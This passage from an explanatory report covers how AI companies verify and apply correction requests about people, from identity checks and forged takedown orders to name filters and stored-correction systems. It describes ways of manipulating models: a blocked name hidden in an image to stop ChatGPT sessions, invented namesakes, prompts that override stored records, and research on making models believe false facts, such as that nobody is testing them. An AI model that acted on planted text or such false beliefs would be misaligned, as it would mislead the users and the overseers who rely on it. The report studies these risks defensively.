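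Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, thinks the danger may be overestimated. He tried several public image models and found that they imitated the look of a document but not the textures of its inks, printing and security features. He suspects that OnlyFake mostly filled in ready-made templates with ordinary editing software. This is a qualitative study by one examiner, but the objection is reasonable. It is less reassuring for companies that accept uploaded scans, because a scan loses many of those physical features and the employee who checks it is unlikely to be a forensic expert. Di Martino and colleagues also got past the checks of seven organisations without using AI.

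### Proving a name without sending a document

A picture of a card is weak evidence because anyone can edit a picture. The EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app, replaces the picture with data that a public authority has signed cryptographically. It also lets the user reveal some details and keep others private. In outline, it works like this:

1. An issuer that the state has approved confirms who the user is and creates a credential with separate fields for surname, first name, date of birth and so on.
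2. For each field, the issuer's software adds a long random string and computes a *hash*, a short code that anyone can recompute from the field and the string but that nobody can practically reverse. The issuer signs the list of hashes, along with a public key whose secret counterpart stays protected on the user's device or in secure hardware linked to it.
3. A company asks for particular fields, such as name and date of birth, and sends a fresh random number. The app shows the user who is asking and for what, and the user agrees or refuses.
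4. The app sends the chosen fields with their random strings, the signed list of hashes, and the company's number signed with the secret key.
5. The company's software recomputes the hashes, looks for them in the list and checks both signatures.

If somebody changes a letter of the name, its hash no longer matches. A thief cannot reuse an old reply, because the next request comes with a different number. The random strings protect the fields the user keeps private. Without them, a company could hash every date in the past 110 years, about 40,000 dates, and see which one matched.

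The accountant could therefore prove her name and date of birth without revealing her address or document number. The wallet would have stopped the altered card image of 2019, but it would not stop the convicted Jane Roe, whose credential is just as genuine. The company would still have to work out which person the chatbot's answer describes.

Few people can use the EU digital identity wallet yet. EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer one, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. He expects the launch in the first half of 2027. Use will be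 optional, so companies will need another way to check people who do not want a wallet.

### Representatives, children and the dead

When a lawyer or relative writes on someone's behalf, the company has to check who the representative is, whether they have authority to act, and whom the statement concerns. The Board leaves the form of authority to national law, such as the rules on powers of attorney, and suggests looking up lawyers in the bar's register. Some businesses send requests to many companies through an online portal, and the Board expects the recipient to check that the portal is acting for the person.

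A child's data rights belong to the child, though a parent can usually exercise them. The Board says the child's best interests should guide the decision. The murder story about Holmen was also about his sons, for example, so he could presumably ask for a correction on their behalf as well as his own. A company should be more careful if the request would hide something about the parent, or if separated parents disagree.

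The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, but member states may make their own rules. The family of the chemistry professor whom ChatGPT misdescribed would therefore need a national law that helps them, or have to rely on the company's goodwill. A widow could still act on her own behalf if the false story also said something about her.

### People who cannot safely identify themselves

Some people have no valid documents, and a refugee may be unable to ask the issuing state for new ones. Someone who changed her name to escape a violent partner may have documents, but sending them would link her old name to her new one. OpenAI's "alternative proof" could help, but the company does not explain on its help page what qualifies. A lawyer or a recognised support organisation could confirm the person's identity to the company without passing on the documents.

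A government can also impersonate the person it wants to silence. Lauradoux (2022), in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, points out that a government can forge official documents or reuse copies it already has. It could pose as an exiled journalist and ask a company to remove her reporting from a chatbot's answers. An identity wallet might not prevent this, because the state also controls who issues the credentials. Lauradoux recommends combining several kinds of proof, or requiring proof that the requester is a live person. For a journalist, a message to the address on her newspaper's website would be a useful second check, since her government does not control that address.

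### Matching the check to the stakes

Strict checks put off people who have already suffered harm. A man whom a chatbot has called a murderer may not want to send his passport to the company that runs it. The number of people who give up is hard to know because the company never hears from them. A company that keeps passport scans also builds up a collection that would be very useful to impostors.

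The best response is to demand more proof of identity only when an impostor could do more damage. If a murder story has no source and contradicts the public record, it hardly matters who reports it, because even a stranger pretending to be Holmen would help him by getting it removed. A confirmed email address should be enough to start such a review, and the company could stop the model from repeating the claim while it investigates.

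The requester's identity matters much more when someone wants a model to state a new fact about a person or to stop stating a true one. Only the surgeon should be able to ask a chatbot to leave out her career, so the company could reasonably require a wallet credential or a live check against a document. It could also write to her at an address it found independently and wait for her reply before changing anything. For most requests, it could delete the evidence after the check and keep only a short record of it, as the Board recommends.

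This only works if the requested change determines how much proof is required. The rail operator's passport rule failed because the impostor could persuade the operator to accept an envelope instead. A requester who cannot provide the usual proof should get an alternative that is equally hard to fake, and the employee who reads the complaint should not be allowed to accept weaker proof.

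## Deciding whether the requested correction is true

The hardest requester to handle is someone like the convicted Jane Roe, who passes every identity check and wants a true statement removed. To stop her, somebody has to find out whether she stole the money. Little public evidence exists about false requests to AI companies, but search engines have dealt with them for more than a decade.

### Forged court orders

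In 2016 somebody sent Google a Florida court judgment declaring a business newspaper's article libellous, and Google removed the article from its search results. The judgment was a forgery. Its case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and the company in the article had never sued the reporter. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, describes the case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*. He looked at US libel orders that people had submitted to Google between 2012 and October 2016. About 700 seemed legitimate. He also found:

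- over 90 apparent forgeries, a few of them from after October 2016
- about 30 cases in which the defendant probably didn't exist
- about 30 in which a real person seems to have falsely admitted writing the text
- about 60 in which the plaintiff made no real effort to find the defendant and won by default
- about 10 aimed at government documents or newspaper articles that the defendant clearly hadn't written

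Forgeries are the easiest of these to catch, because the court can confirm whether it issued the order. Techdirt's *Aspiring Actor Forges Court Order To Delist Content, Gets Busted* (2017) describes an Ohio case in which no hearing had taken place. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry'* reports that after Volokh wrote about the man's conviction for contempt over a forged order, somebody tried to get that post removed with what looked like another forgery.

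A fake defendant is harder to spot. The plaintiff sends the court a complaint and a reply in the defendant's name that admits everything. The judge approves the apparent agreement, so the order is genuine and appears in the court's records. ABA Journal's *Are lawsuits using fake defendants to get material removed from websites?* describes about 25 suits with similar snippets of legal language. Fifteen gave an address for the defendant, and a private investigator found none of the defendants at those addresses.

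A complaint may be true even if the evidence submitted for it is forged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* describes a convicted forger who ran small record labels and was upset about blog statements he considered libellous. A reviewer who catches a forgery should reject the document and become much more suspicious of the complaint, without ruling it out.

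### Eliminalia and the invented namesake

Some people pay professionals to get unfavourable information about them removed. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) investigated Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, using nearly 50,000 leaked documents that named about 1,500 current and former clients. One client was a doctor who had been found guilty of homicide by a court and had reportedly run a torture centre under Chile's dictatorship. Another, a Mexican union leader, paid €110,000 and asked the firm to remove roughly 300 articles.

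Daniel Sánchez, a journalist at the small Mexican outlet Página 66, had reported that a surveillance company had links to corruption and tax fraud. The founder of its parent company hired Eliminalia in 2019. Sánchez then received an email, signed as the European Union's "Compliance Department", which claimed that his article broke the GDPR. After he ignored it, his web host received a copyright complaint that linked to a copy of his article with another author's name and an earlier date. The host told him to remove the article or lose the site, and he removed it.

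The network was discovered partly because Eliminalia sent a similar email to Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent media. Qurium's technical director traced the email to the firm and found that the lawyer who signed it did not exist. According to Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered*, the firm had been backdating copies since at least 2017 and also ran hundreds of sites that automatically copied real news but skipped stories its clients disliked.

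Another of Eliminalia's tricks should worry AI companies more. In 2019 an employee told a client that the firm would publish flattering articles about an invented person with the client's name. AI models already confuse real people who share a name, and a convict could exploit this. A convicted Jane Roe could put up a website for an imaginary accountant of the same name and then complain, with links, that the chatbot has mixed up two women. A reviewer should therefore look for the second woman in a professional register or in pages that are clearly older than the dispute. The date on an article can be faked, but an independent web archive may show when it really appeared.

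Such tricks still work, at least for a while. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* reports that Google removed a Press Gazette investigation from its search results in March 2026 after a bogus copyright complaint and restored it by the end of the month.

Outsiders usually discover these frauds because search engines leave traces. Google forwards many requests to Lumen, a public archive, and Volokh says in Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* that he would not have known about most of his cases without it. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a search of Lumen for one unusual phrase that turned up 180 identical complaints from fake companies. EDMO's *Whitewashing the web* describes a researcher in Malta who became suspicious when Google's results included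 a note that some pages were missing because of plagiarism claims. A chatbot's answer that leaves out a fraud conviction looks like any other answer, so readers would have no reason to suspect that something is missing.

### How much evidence the law asks for

The leading European case began when two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's business model. They said the articles were inaccurate, and Google replied that it did not know whether they were. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022) requires the requester to show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is "manifestly inaccurate". The requester has to supply only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and does not need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. The search engine does not have to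 look for facts missing from the request.

If the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine can refuse the request, and the requester can go to a regulator or a court. Once the search engine knows of the proceedings, it must warn users about them. This warning is a useful alternative to deleting the claim or leaving it unmarked, because readers learn that someone disputes it.

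The ruling concerned links to other people's articles, whereas a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own statement. That is why the Munich court made Google prove its most damaging claims. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed proof under the right to rectification itself in *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), about a person whose gender a Hungarian register had recorded wrongly. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but it could not insist on proof of surgery. So a company can ask for evidence, but there are limits on what it can demand.

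California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2026), has more detailed rules. A business must consider all the circumstances, including the kind of information, its source and any documents either side has. It can refuse a correction if the disputed information is more likely than not accurate. If the business has no supporting documents and did not create the information, the person's word may be enough. The business can ask for less paperwork when the information is harming the person.

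The California rules also let a business refuse a request if it has a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent or abusive, but it has to explain why. It can refuse a request that it already denied within the past six months, unless the person provides new evidence. It can delete disputed information instead of correcting it only if deletion does not hurt the person or the person agrees. California's privacy law exempts much publicly available information, so these rules may not apply to many chatbot answers, but they would be a sensible starting point for a company writing its own.

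Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data demand that a company restrict its use while the company checks it. The company can still store the data but can use it only in limited cases, such as to protect another person's rights or an important public interest. A company would normally have to stop its chatbot from repeating the claim until the check is finished. That would have helped Holmen immediately. It could also help a politician who disputes a true report three weeks before an election, since the check could easily outlast the campaign. In such a case, the company should use the public-interest exception and keep the report in the chatbot's answer, together with the politician's denial.

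### What a company can check for itself

Article 18 assumes that the company will verify the data, but on its help page OpenAI rules out independent investigation of disputed facts. Google similarly notes in its *Right to be Forgotten Overview* that, unlike a court, it cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence. In its *Submission to the public consultation on Guidelines 5/2019*, Google wrote that it decides the vast majority of cases using only information from the requester, and that abusive or fraudulent requests are extremely hard to detect.

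Both companies have a point, because OpenAI should not privately decide who emptied an accountant's client account. But many checks are much easier. Volokh believes Google compares most of the orders it receives with court records. OpenAI could do the same, and its product can search the web for the original article. A reviewer could also send the publisher the disputed sentence, without naming the requester, and ask whether it stands by its report. Google defends telling publishers about delistings partly by arguing that they are better placed to recognise a fraudulent request.

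### Opinions, old facts and disputed facts

Some requests are about statements that are not simply true or false. If a chatbot calls a surgeon "arrogant", no document can prove or disprove it. But a reviewer can check whether a patient wrote that in a review, and whether the chatbot presented one patient's opinion as fact. The right correction may be to add "according to one patient", or to drop the remark because it tells users so little.

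Some claims were once true but are now outdated. Google gives the example of a report about an upcoming trial that ended without a conviction. If a surgeon was facing trial in 2021 and a jury acquitted her in 2022, an answer that mentions only the trial misleads people. Replacing the outdated claim works well here, because the verdict is easy to verify and deleting the whole story could leave users with old rumours. A spent conviction is different because it is still true, so the company only has to decide whether people still need to know about it.

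A fact is contested when serious sources disagree about it or the person denies a well-documented allegation. A company should not accept one side's version just because that side requested a correction. When reliable sources give different birth dates, Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons is to include them all and note the discrepancy rather than choose the most likely one, and a chatbot could do the same.

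### When the subject is the best source

Only Reuben Binns could immediately tell that he had never spoken to the website that quoted him. People are also good sources on their own birthdays, names and intentions, especially when they gain nothing by lying, but they are much worse sources on whether they committed a crime.

In 2012, the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's article on his novel *The Human Stain*. The article described the book as allegedly inspired by Anatole Broyard, a literary critic who, like its main character, had passed as white. Roth wrote in *An Open Letter to Wikipedia* that the real inspiration was his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist who had been investigated after using an ambiguous word about two absent students. When Roth had requested the correction through a representative, an administrator accepted that an author is "the greatest authority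 on their own work" but still wanted a secondary source.

The editors had an argument. The Longest Now's *Open Letterer* (2012) quotes a comment from Wikipedia's discussion page saying that the passage described the novel's critical reception and reported one critic's view neutrally. Roth knew better than anyone what had inspired him, but his account did not change the fact that critics had suspected Broyard. His word was not quite conclusive even about his inspiration, since he admitted in the letter that in 1958 he had heard a rumour about Broyard's ancestry.

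The New Yorker published Roth's open letter, and by that afternoon the Wikipedia article included his account (Associated Press, 2012). The result was sensible, but very few other people could get an open letter published there. An AI company should let people make a statement about themselves on the correction form, and have the model attribute it to them.

Wikipedia's policy lets editors use what people publish about themselves only if it is not unduly self-serving, makes no claims about others, and is clearly authentic. Editors must immediately remove contentious claims about living people that have no good source, whether flattering or damaging, and anyone who wants to restore a claim has to provide the evidence. Removing a poorly sourced claim therefore takes less evidence than adding a new one. But a well-documented and noteworthy allegation about a public figure stays, even if the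 person dislikes it, and the article should include any denial.

### How sure the company should be

An example with invented numbers shows why suppression might need less proof than replacement. Let *p* be the chance that the requester is right, after the reviewer has considered all the evidence. The table gives the harm from each decision. A harm of −2 is a small benefit, because users learn the truth as well as no longer hearing the falsehood.

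| Decision | Harm if the requester is right | Harm if the requester is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim | 10 | 0 |
| Suppress it | 0 | 4 |
| Replace it | −2 | 20 |

Replacing a true claim with a false one is the worst outcome, because the company then spreads the requester's lie. If *p* is the probability that the requested correction is true, the expected harm is 10*p* for leaving the claim, 4(1 − *p*) for suppressing it and 20(1 − *p*) − 2*p* for replacing it.

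Suppressing the claim is better than leaving it when 4(1 − *p*) is less than 10*p*, which means *p* is above 4/14, or about 0.29. Replacing the claim is better than suppressing it when 20(1 − *p*) − 2*p* is less than 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 16/18, or about 0.89. Between those values, the company should suppress the claim without replacing it.

If all of Volokh's roughly 220 suspicious orders were attempts to hide the truth and all 700 others were sound, an unchecked order would give a *p* of about 0.76. Checking court records would remove the 90 or so forgeries and raise *p* to about 0.84. The true figures could be lower, because these are old American cases and some of the 700 may also be fraudulent. On these numbers, even an order found in the court's records justifies suppression but not replacement. To go beyond suppression, the reviewer should try to reach whoever wrote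 the disputed text, as Volokh recommends.

California's "more likely than not" test for correcting a record amounts to a probability threshold of 0.5, which would be too low for replacing a model's claim about someone and too high for suppressing it.

The thresholds depend heavily on the harms. If replacement had a benefit of 8 instead of 2, as it might for the accountant, the threshold for replacement would fall from 0.89 to 16/24, or about 0.67.

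### Whether easy suppression rewards wrongdoers

One objection is that people with something to hide usually want suppression. Eliminalia's clients would have benefited from a company that removes claims it thinks have only a 30% chance of being false.

Good evidence against a requester makes *p* very small. If a court record clearly matches the convicted woman, her chance of being right might be 1 in 100, and the company should refuse her under either threshold. But the rule is more generous to people whose misconduct has left little evidence, such as a businessman whom only one small newspaper has investigated.

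The harm of 4 is also far too low for hiding some truths. If a surgeon has injured patients and hiding this does a harm of 30, the threshold for suppression becomes 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. A company should therefore ask who would rely on the information before deciding how much proof to require.

A low threshold will also attract more liars. With the original numbers, granting 100 honest requests prevents a harm of 1,000, and granting 250 dishonest ones, each causing a harm of 4, cancels that benefit. If each dishonest request hides something as serious as the surgeon's record, 34 are enough. Eliminalia alone had about 1,500 clients. The company cannot set *p* once from its past experience, because the mix of requesters changes as reputation firms learn what works.

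Suppressing a claim can also mislead people almost as badly as making a false statement. A patient who asks whether a surgeon has ever injured anyone, and gets a positive summary of her career, will reasonably conclude that the surgeon has not. A chatbot that has suppressed a claim should at least avoid implying a clean record. It could say that it cannot give a reliable answer and suggest checking the medical register.

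So the objection is right about many cases. A low standard of proof makes sense when a damaging claim has no identifiable source, as in Holmen's case, because removing the claim probably won't hide anything true. When a reliable source reports conduct that could hurt other people, the company should demand strong evidence before it suppresses that information. If the evidence is mixed, the chatbot can name and quote the source and add that the person denies the claim.

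## Changing the answer without changing the model: name filters and stored corrections

Once a company decides to grant a correction request, the quickest fix is to change the software around the model. Name filters are easy to build, but they block far too much because they stop every answer containing the name. Stored corrections give the model an approved text before it answers. They can be much more precise, as long as the software identifies which person the user is asking about and the model follows the text.

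### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, then deleted the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that even asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the error. People soon found five more names that ended a conversation: Brian Hood, the Australian mayor; Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert; David Faber, a television anchor; and the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

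Zittrain described his own case in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). He asked ChatGPT who founded the center, a Harvard research centre he co-founded. It named two colleagues and left him out, and when he pressed it, it stopped with the error. But it ran normally if it wrote his name with his middle initial, or if he told it to say "banana" instead of his name. A separate filter was apparently checking the text for an exact name after the model had composed it.

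Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the blocks did not affect the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. So the filter did not protect Hood in another company's app that ran on the same model.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer and lifted the block on his name within days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The company told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that had hardly changed since, and OpenAI planned to build something more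 refined.

OpenAI blocked some people's names without being asked. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and blocked his because of what the model made up about him. Turley had complained publicly after ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him, but he told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he describes being "effectively disappeared" for more than a year. Yet Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, was not blocked when Ars Technica tried his name.

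A name filter also affects every namesake. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool had flagged, or whether it had flagged a particular person at all. One possibility is a theatre historian who died in 2023. Officials had confused him with a Chechen terrorist who used his name as an alias.

Outsiders could also use the filter against other users. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in an image of a maths equation. When ChatGPT read the image, the session stopped, and a user who had not seen the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it. An accurate newspaper article about Hood could accidentally have the same effect.

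It is unclear whether any of these blocks remain. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and repeatedly got the error. The group accuses OpenAI of political censorship, but anyone could easily have repeated its test. Nobody seems to have published a later test. OpenAI's current removal procedure is supposed to keep particular information out of answers, which would not require blocking a whole name.

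Filters can also fail by covering only one of a company's products, which seems to have happened at Meta. In his complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), Robby Starbuck alleges that Meta responded to his warnings by removing his name from its AI's written answers. He says he then learned in April 2025 that a voice feature on Instagram was producing new and worse falsehoods about him. If he is right, Meta fixed one product and forgot that another used the same model or training data.

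A narrower filter could stop an answer only if "Jane Roe" and "embezzlement" appeared close together, leaving the chatbot free to describe the accountant's career. But it would miss "Roe stole from her clients" and block "Jane Roe was falsely accused of embezzlement". It would also hide the other woman's conviction. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that hard-coded blocks are neither sustainable nor scalable, which seems right for a permanent remedy. A narrow filter makes more sense as an emergency measure. OpenAI could have blocked the murder story about Holmen within hours and then spent a few weeks on a better fix.

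### How a stored correction works

A stored correction begins with a short record that a reviewer has approved. The accountant's might read: "Two women are named Jane Roe. The accountant who works in Leeds has no conviction for embezzlement. A court convicted the other woman in 2019." The record should also give its sources and the date of the last check.

When a user asks a question, the software then has to do the following:

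1. **Detect a person.** The software looks for names in the question, including misspellings and shortened forms. It needs the rest of the conversation too, because "Has she ever been to prison?" contains no name.
2. **Find the right record.** It searches the store for that name and compares details such as the person's job and city. If the user has written only "Jane Roe", it may have to ask which one.
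3. **Decide whether the record applies.** A question about the accountant's office hours has nothing to do with the conviction.
4. **Insert the record.** The software adds the text to the prompt, with an instruction on how to use it.
5. **Generate an answer.** The model produces a draft with the record in front of it.
6. **Check the draft.** A second program looks for the disputed claim. If the claim is still there, the software can try again or withhold that part of the answer.

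The third step keeps a correction from harming the person it is meant to help. Suppose Holmen's record says that he did not murder his children. If the software inserts the record whenever somebody mentions him, the chatbot may tell his new neighbour about a murder accusation the neighbour had never heard of. The software should insert the record only when the question concerns the accusation or the model's draft repeats it.

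Checking the draft also helps when the question names nobody. If a user asks which accountants in Leeds have been convicted of fraud, the software finds no name in the question to look up. But if the draft contains "Jane Roe", the software can fetch her record and have the model start again.

A record can suppress a claim as well as replace it. If the reviewer could not determine whether a surgeon injured a patient, the record can include an instruction to reply that the model has no reliable answer, which is better than an unexplained error message.

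### From SERAC to LightEdit

Researchers first built this kind of system to keep models up to date. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which stores edits outside the model and adds two smaller models. One of them, the scope classifier, reads an edit together with a question and estimates whether the edit applies. Its training examples are pairs labelled 1 if the edit applies and 0 if it does not. When an edit applies, the other small model, called the counterfactual model, answers instead of the main one. Training adjusts it to make the right answer as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

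−log *p*(answer | edit, question)

The researchers trained the two models separately, so an engineer can more easily tell whether SERAC selected the wrong edit or misapplied the right one. But a small model writes the corrected answers, so a complicated question about Jane Roe's career could get a noticeably worse reply than one about anybody else.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, a newer system that lets the main model write the answer. LightEdit retrieves the five stored facts most similar to the question. A small language model called the selector then processes each fact together with the question and keeps those it rates as more likely relevant than not. If it keeps none, the question goes to the main model unchanged. The researchers trained the selector on only 1,000 examples.

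LightEdit also reduces the pull of the old answer. It does this only for the first token, because the rest of an answer tends to follow from how it starts. In effect, each possible first token *x* gets the score

log *p*(*x* | new fact, question) − 0.2 × log *p*(*x* | old knowledge alone)

Suppose a model has learned that someone studied at the Illinois Institute of Technology, but the stored fact is that they studied at the University of Michigan. Without the stored fact, the model gives "Illinois" a probability of 90% and "University" 2%. With it, the figures are 50% and 40%, so the model would still choose "Illinois". The adjustment amounts to dividing each new probability by the old one raised to the power 0.2. "Illinois" then scores 0.50/0.90^0.2, or about 0.51, and "University" scores 0.40/0.02^0.2, or about 0.87, so the model starts its answer with "University".

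Jung and colleagues tested LightEdit with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after adding 1,000 facts one after another, on three standard sets of questions:

| Question set | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the question is reworded | Leaves other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Counterfact | 99.7% | 81.4% | 97.8% |
| RIPE | 98.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% |

The selector matters most for avoiding side effects. When the researchers removed it on ZSRE, the share of other answers that stayed the same fell from 99.7% to 46%, because irrelevant facts in the prompt changed what the model wrote. Removing only the first-token adjustment lowered the share of cases where the model gave the new answer from 95.4% to 89.8%. Adjusting every token instead of only the first lowered it further, to 84.8%.

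Storing a fact took almost no time, and answering a question took about a fifth of a second. The model averaged 0.609 on four general tests before the edits and 0.611 after them, so the stored facts did no visible damage to its other abilities.

These are good results, but the test questions have short answers, such as the name of a university. A chatbot's answer about a person can run to several paragraphs, and it will probably begin with "Jane Roe is" whether or not it goes on to mention a conviction, so adjusting the first token would not help much. On Counterfact, reworded questions still produced the old answer or another wrong one almost a fifth of the time. These question sets were also not designed to test whether a system can tell apart two people with the same name.

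### When the record goes to the wrong Jane Roe

Even a very accurate selector can make many mistakes if most questions are about somebody else. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions that name Jane Roe, and 50 of them concern the accountant. The selector inserts her record for 95% of those 50 and for 1% of the other 950. On average, it uses the record correctly 47.5 times and wrongly 9.5 times, so one use in six is a mistake. It also misses 2.5 questions about her.

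In general, if *b* is the share of questions about the requester, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false triggers, the share of uses that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*]

The result depends heavily on how well known the namesakes are. All the rows below assume a detection rate of 95%.

| Questions about the requester, out of 1,000 | False triggers | Correct uses | Wrong uses | Share wrong |
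|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 50 | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 68% |

The last row could describe a private person who shares a name with a celebrity. Most uses of her record would then be mistakes, even though the software wrongly inserts it for only one in every hundred questions about other people.

The harm from this depends on the record's wording. If the reviewer writes only "Jane Roe has no conviction" in the accountant's record, each of the 9.5 wrong uses may give an employer a false answer about the convicted woman. If the reviewer writes that there are two women and one of them has a conviction, the record is true whichever woman the employer means. The reviewer should word every record so that it stays true when the software inserts it by mistake.

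Even so, a third Jane Roe, a violinist, may not want the chatbot to bring up embezzlement when someone asks about her concerts. The company therefore still needs the third step. It should test the false-trigger rate on questions about real namesakes rather than on unrelated questions, which are much easier to reject.

### Whether the model follows the record

A record only helps if the model uses it. Current commercial models mostly answer according to the supplied text, at least in simple tests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and put a false statement before each one, such as the wrong director for an obscure film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers that matched the false statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

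The models accepted a new claim less often when they had already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata showed the models their earlier answers, told them that a new source disagreed, and asked again. Claude accepted the new claim 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A company should therefore insert a record before the model first answers, rather than wait for the user to question the answer.

In these conversations, the models also changed their answers less often when the facts were well known. For Llama 4 Maverick, acceptance fell from 84.6% for the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects to 53.8% for the most-viewed third. This is encouraging for most requesters, because a model has seen little about a private person, so a record should more easily override what it learned in training. Correcting answers about Starbuck would probably be harder than correcting answers about Holmen,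 who is less well known.

However, popularity may not be the best guide for disputed claims. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments in which models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect when he used how often people had edited the relevant Wikidata entries as a measure, but his questions were about stable facts, such as who wrote a book. An accusation of fraud is more like the disputed facts, so his figures may be too high for such a claim.

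A user can also get around a record without meaning to. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the supplied statement only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who types "don't look anything up, just tell me what you know about Jane Roe" might get the old accusation again. A company can give its record more authority than the statements in his test had by putting it in the system prompt and explaining why it is there, but it should still check the draft.

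Open models seem to be less predictable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 of them false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They also tested five other kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and companies' founders. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but model families differed widely. Changing only the wording of the question could shift how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

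Capitals are among the best-known facts, and some of these models are small or old, so the results do not contradict the high figures for commercial models. They do show that a company has to test a record with many wordings of a question, not just one, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

The same experiments are of some help in writing records. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false claim when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it than when a single bare sentence stated it, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. Putting unrelated text between the claim and the question had mixed effects. One older model followed the claim 93% of the time instead of 29%, while some newer ones followed it up to 39 percentage points less often. A record should therefore explain the correction in a few connected sentences, and the company should test where in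 the prompt it works best.

### Training a model to accept supplied facts

A company might be able to train a model to follow its records more reliably. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried something similar in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, but their purpose was to test how models behave under false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. The usual way to give a model false beliefs is *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model further on many generated texts that all treat a chosen fact as true. It needs a new round of training for every set of facts.

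They trained one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. This was meant to teach the model to treat whatever appeared in that place as true. They then supplied facts that were not in its training data.

Before training, 9% of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted on the new fact without citing the prompt. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised the share by roughly the same amount.

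Sutradhar and Roger's measure is too strict for corrections. They counted an answer as a failure if the model mentioned, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from its prompt, because they needed the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A company correcting an error doesn't need that, and "according to a correction on file, these are two different people" would be a good answer. Users might even prefer it, because they can see why the chatbot disagrees with what they have read elsewhere.

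The untrained model therefore did somewhat better than 0.09 suggests, though not well. In a smaller test with 80 facts, it acted on the supplied fact in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of answers. Many of the facts were absurd, such as the claim that light travels slower than sound, so rejecting them was reasonable. The model should accept a true statement about an accountant more readily.

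The difference was larger in a 27-billion-parameter model. After training, it acted on the supplied facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Although this is a poor result for Sutradhar and Roger's purposes, it is quite a good one for corrections.

Push-back from users is a more serious problem. The researchers had a simulated user ask "Are you sure?" and then insist that reliable sources contradicted the model. Models trained this way gave up the supplied fact more often than models trained on that fact itself. Slocum and colleagues had also found prompting weaker than synthetic document finetuning. Corrections will often meet push-back, because someone who has read that Jane Roe is an embezzler is likely to object when the chatbot denies it.

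Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a tool for research, not for deployed models. A company would be unwise to copy it directly, since a model trained to accept anything in its records would also accept whatever a dishonest requester got into them. It would be safer to train a model to cite its records, explain them when a user objects, and change its answer only if the user provides real evidence.

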